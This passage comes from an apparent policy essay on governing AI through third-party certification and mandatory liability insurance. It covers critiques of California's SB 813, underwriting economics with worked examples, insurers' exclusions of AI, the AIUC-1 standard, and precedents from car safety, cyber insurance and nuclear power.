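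The most detailed criticism is in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the immunity version. It describes a hypothetical company that notices serious safety problems in the certified software of its self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue the company or the developer because neither intended the death. Ball's plan would have avoided this result because it excludes both self-driving cars and reckless behavior, but the bill had neither exception.

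The committee's staff also predicted a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's status but would have had few ways to find out if the certifier had become lax. The bill left each certifier to audit its own independence from the industry. Once certified, a developer would have had little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers.

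Immunity might also have attracted the makers of the riskiest products, since they would have had the most to gain from it. A developer that expected to pay $800,000 in damages would have benefited far more than one that expected to pay $50,000. A good certifier would have turned the riskiest companies away, but they could then have applied to a lax one.

Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. The bill it sponsored could therefore have given it considerable power over its competitors' market. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no money from corporations, which makes a simple profit motive less likely. Some critics also had interests of their own. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already judge whether a company had been careful, and the group represents lawyers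 who bring such cases.

Industry groups mostly had different complaints. TechNet, a trade association, warned that California, Connecticut and Ohio were developing separate versions of the idea and that companies might face conflicting definitions of good practice. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, thought California should decide which uses of AI need an outside check before approving the checkers. It also complained that the law sets no minimum experience for an IVO and does not require accreditation or independently validated methods, though OpenAI itself supported the law.

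These are reasonable criticisms of the final text, which leaves nearly everything to the agency. But the alliance would instead have companies run their own risk management programs and write their own impact assessments, so only the companies would judge their products.

The Business Software Alliance also predicted that the evidence clause would push companies into buying audits for fear of looking careless in court. It wanted the law to state that not having an audit is not, by itself, evidence of negligence. The final law provides only that a company isn't liable solely for failing to follow an identified standard. If companies buy audits for this reason, many will probably look for the cheapest one that a court would accept.

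## Mandatory liability insurance: insurers as the outside check

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which LawAI republished in 2026, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then assess the developers' models. Developers would still choose and pay their assessor, as they typically would under the private certification plans Weil criticizes. But a private certifier that approves a dangerous product seldom has to pay for the damage, though it may lose its license. An insurer that underestimated a model's risk would lose its own money when victims sued.

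Mandatory insurance works as a check only if victims can sue. A liability insurer pays what its client owes, so it pays nothing for a developer's carelessness if the developer isn't liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a group of California experts whose draft had suggested that insurance could work without liability. The Trump administration has since embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who will pay.

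### From application to claim

Before selling a policy, an insurer would examine the developer's models, safeguards and past accidents, or hire specialists to do so. This process, called *underwriting*, ends in either a refusal or an offer, which includes a premium and usually some conditions. For example, the insurer might require the developer to check before every hacking test that its test computers are cut off from the internet. While the policy runs, the insurer can audit the developer or monitor it directly, as some car insurers do with devices that record how their clients drive. After an accident, the insurer investigates the claim and can refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms.

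Without any order from a regulator, a bad assessment would raise a developer's premium, and a developer that no insurer accepted could not legally operate. A developer refused by one insurer could try others, and would look for a cheap one. An insurer that charged too little because it assessed risk carelessly would eventually lose money on claims, but with rare disasters this can take a long time. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges far too little for it still has about a 90 percent chance of going a century without a claim.

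### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that fraudsters trick the agent and the company owes its clients $10 million. The insurer starts from

expected loss = probability of the loss × size of the loss,

which is $200,000. It then adds, say, 30 percent for its costs, its profit and the capital it must hold. The company could have a person approve large payments, which would cost $50,000 a year and halve the chance of the loss.

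| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $10 million loss | 2% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Premium | $260,000 | $130,000 |
| Premium plus cost of the safeguard | $260,000 | $180,000 |
| Expected yearly cost to an uninsured company with only $3 million | $60,000 | $80,000 |

The insured company gains $80,000 a year by installing the safeguard. The uninsured company would do better without it, because it can never lose more than its $3 million. A company rich enough to pay the full $10 million would have good reason to install the safeguard even without insurance. Compulsory insurance therefore makes the most difference to companies that could not fully pay for the harm they cause.

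The discount depends on the insurer knowing which clients have the safeguard. If half of them had it and the insurer couldn't tell which, it might charge everyone the average premium of $195,000. A client could then save $50,000 a year by dropping the safeguard. Insurers call this *moral hazard*. If the law didn't require insurance, the most careful companies might also stop buying it, leaving the insurer with the worst risks (*adverse selection*). An insurer needs good access to its clients' systems to avoid both problems.

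### Losses too large or too alike

An insurer may also be unable to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and its insurer has $2 billion to lose. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million. A safeguard that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the insurer just $1 million, so the insurer would not offer a discount large enough to pay for it. Most policies also cap the payout, which further reduces how much the insurer stands to lose.

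Insurers also rely on accidents striking only a few clients at a time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, gives the example of an insurer that sells flood policies for £100 each. Each client has a 10 percent chance of a flood that costs the insurer £600. With ten clients and no reserves, the insurer goes bankrupt if two or more have floods, and the chance of that is 26 percent. With 100 clients it can survive 16 floods, and the chance of more is about 2 percent. But if all 100 live on the same river and flood together, the chance of bankruptcy is 10 percent, and selling more policies won't reduce it.

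Companies that build on the same AI model could all suffer losses from the same defect at once. For example, one defect could produce wrong medical advice in hundreds of clinics on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

### Insurers are mostly backing away

The quotation comes from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS that gives the fullest account of the current market. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the paper, which recommends, among other things, that governments license them.

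CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers have filed for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that it used AI. Insurers that get permission may still not use it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

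Insurers struggle partly because they can't see what they would be covering. Mosaic, another insurer, called the technology too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including the tests for the largest possible loss and for whether the insurer knows enough about the client.

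Many older policies are "silent" on AI, meaning they neither mention it nor exclude it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that some losses were covered, some were excluded and some fell under silent coverage. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a sales campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

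Insurance doesn't make AI safer when policies overlook its risks or exclude them. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk doesn't charge for it, and one that excludes every use of AI has no reason to distinguish careful clients from careless ones. CSIS calls the effect of such exclusions regulation "by withdrawal" and argues that, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That seems overstated so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept releasing models, although OpenAI reportedly has only up to $300 million of cover for AI risks and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

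Two other commentators on the retreat also have a commercial interest in it. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a broker that earns money by arranging insurance, warned in October that broad exclusions would cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply the evidence that insurers would need to price AI risks, said in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, are less worried. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop.

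That market has begun, with small limits. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the client and pays if the AI does worse. Armilla AI covers mistakes such as invented facts, up to $25 million per client. But other insurers back the policies Armilla sells, so the company that judges the risk does not bear most of the loss. Weil's argument is weaker for arrangements like this, unless the backers watch Armilla closely.

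If a law required every frontier developer to carry $1 billion of cover, developers might therefore find that nobody sells it. Large developers could set up a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent, as Google and Microsoft have done for other risks. They would then comply without any outsider judging their models. A legislature could ban captives and start with a lower requirement, such as $300 million, but that is less than a third of the smallest property loss that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

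### AIUC-1: no cover without an audit

AIUC has connected auditing and insurance most directly. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets safety and reliability requirements for AI agents. A company that wants AIUC's insurance, which covers up to $50 million, must first be certified against the standard, and third parties evaluate its agents every quarter. Quarterly checks should catch many of the changes that make a yearly audit out of date. Companies also have a commercial reason to accept these checks, because business customers often demand proof of insurance.

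AIUC helps set the standard, certifies agents against it and insures them, so it has an interest in certifying many clients. Having to pay claims should discourage it from certifying too leniently, to the extent that it bears the losses itself. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder only in February 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

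The company also has close ties to the organizations described earlier. One founder was an early Anthropic employee and another, Rajiv Dattani, was METR's chief operating officer, according to Fortune (2025). Dattani also sits on METR's board, according to a disclosure note to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist.

CSIS rejects Weil's criticism of IVOs, partly because an insurer that relied on an IVO's certificate would still have its own money at stake. This is a good argument for combining IVOs with insurance. It would be stronger if the insurer chose the IVO, because otherwise a developer could get its certificate from the most lenient one.

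### Car crashes, hackers and nuclear reactors

Supporters of insurance often cite car safety. American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. It rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and it lobbied for airbags. Trout and colleagues, who all had ties to AIUC when they wrote, say this work contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Most of that fall came before 1959, though, so better roads and other changes must explain much of it. The ratings do seem to measure something useful, since the institute's own research found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its main frontal test were about 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor".

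Insurers had two advantages with cars that they lack with frontier models. Crashes are frequent enough to provide plenty of data, and a crash rarely involves more than a few vehicles.

Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging example. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which CSIS summarizes, concluded that insurers mostly failed to improve their clients' security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

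Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as a second login step besides the password. Trout works for AIUC but did the research before joining. The reply is plausible, but the industry took about two decades to get this far, and better monitoring does not by itself show that fewer attacks succeed.

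Nuclear power is the closest precedent for very large losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant carries private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress has promised to decide on any further compensation. Insurers paid about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and no American accident has yet required the shared fund. Japan's Fukushima disaster cost well over $100 billion, and an American accident of that size could leave taxpayers or victims with most of the cost.

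Nuclear insurers also appear to have judged the danger well with little data. Trout reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate means one incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years. The insurers' estimate is impressive if both figures describe the same kind of event. Trout also gives insurers much of the credit for the industry's improved safety, but federal inspectors were in the same plants, so it is hard to say who deserves credit for the improvement.

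CSIS objects that the nuclear model fits AI badly because there are only about 100 reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while companies have built AI into millions of business processes. The objection is a serious problem for insuring deployers but a smaller one for Weil's proposal, since there are fewer frontier developers than reactors.

Several proposals copy this layered structure. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would combine compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal support for the largest losses. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC, suggests a mutual insurer, owned jointly by the developers, as one way to cover catastrophes. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) adds that such an insurer could enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Members would have a reason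 to be strict, because each would help pay for the others' disasters, but they would also own the insurer that was supposed to check them.

Investors could carry some of the risk instead. Under AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a developer would pay investors a regular fee, and they would put up money in advance and lose it if a defined catastrophe occurred. The money would at least be available when victims needed it. Insurers can also start estimating losses before a disaster happens. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack each year and has insurers calculate what they would lose. It could do the same for a failure of a widely used AI model.

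### Applications that no regulator sees

Weil's mandate is for developers, but ordinary business insurance could extend checks to the many businesses that use AI. Most businesses answer an insurer's questions when they renew a policy each year. New York City doesn't know which employers use hiring software, but an insurer that covers employers against discrimination claims could ask them, and could require a bias audit before renewing. An employer that lied might not be covered if a rejected applicant sued, which is a stronger reason to be honest than a fine it never expects to pay.

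Insurers have only begun to check how their clients use AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 people in the business and found that they collected little information about clients' use of AI. Beazley, a British insurer, now asks clients how they manage AI as a condition of cover.

A $2,000 annual premium wouldn't cover an inspection of a shop's chatbot, so the insurer would probably rely on a form the shop fills out. But an insurer with thousands of clients using the same software could test it once, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests a car model rather than each driver's car. Vendors would have a reason to cooperate, since a poor rating would raise their customers' premiums.

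The customers need this help because developers' contracts leave them with most of the risk. OpenAI's standard terms generally cap what it owes a business customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a clinic that paid $30,000 and faced a $2 million claim over bad advice could recover at most that amount in fees from OpenAI. An injured patient, who never signed the contract, could still try to sue OpenAI directly. Insurance for the clinic is also hard to find. AXA XL's AI cover, for example, is for companies that build or run their own generative models and excludes those that use services such as ChatGPT.

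### Harms that never become claims

An insurer has little financial reason to prevent harm that nobody will sue over. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them won't make a claim, and neither will voters misled by AI-written propaganda. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 hadn't noticed the intrusions. A careful insurer would treat such near misses as a warning of larger claims to come, but only if it heard about them.

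Even when victims can sue, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than for safety. Trout acknowledges that some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid leaving evidence of negligence. This made the client less likely to lose in court but more likely to suffer the same attack again. Trout's remedies are disclosure laws like SB 53 and, for catastrophes, liability that doesn't require proof of negligence, so that insurers would gain less by hiding what went wrong.

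Compulsory insurance helps victims of companies that can't pay, but only up to the policy's limit. If the damages exceed that limit, the company may still be unable to pay the rest, which lawyers call being "judgment proof". Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies share liability for one another's disasters. This would provide more money for victims and give each company a reason to watch its rivals. It would also make careful developers pay for disasters caused by reckless ones, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt them all.
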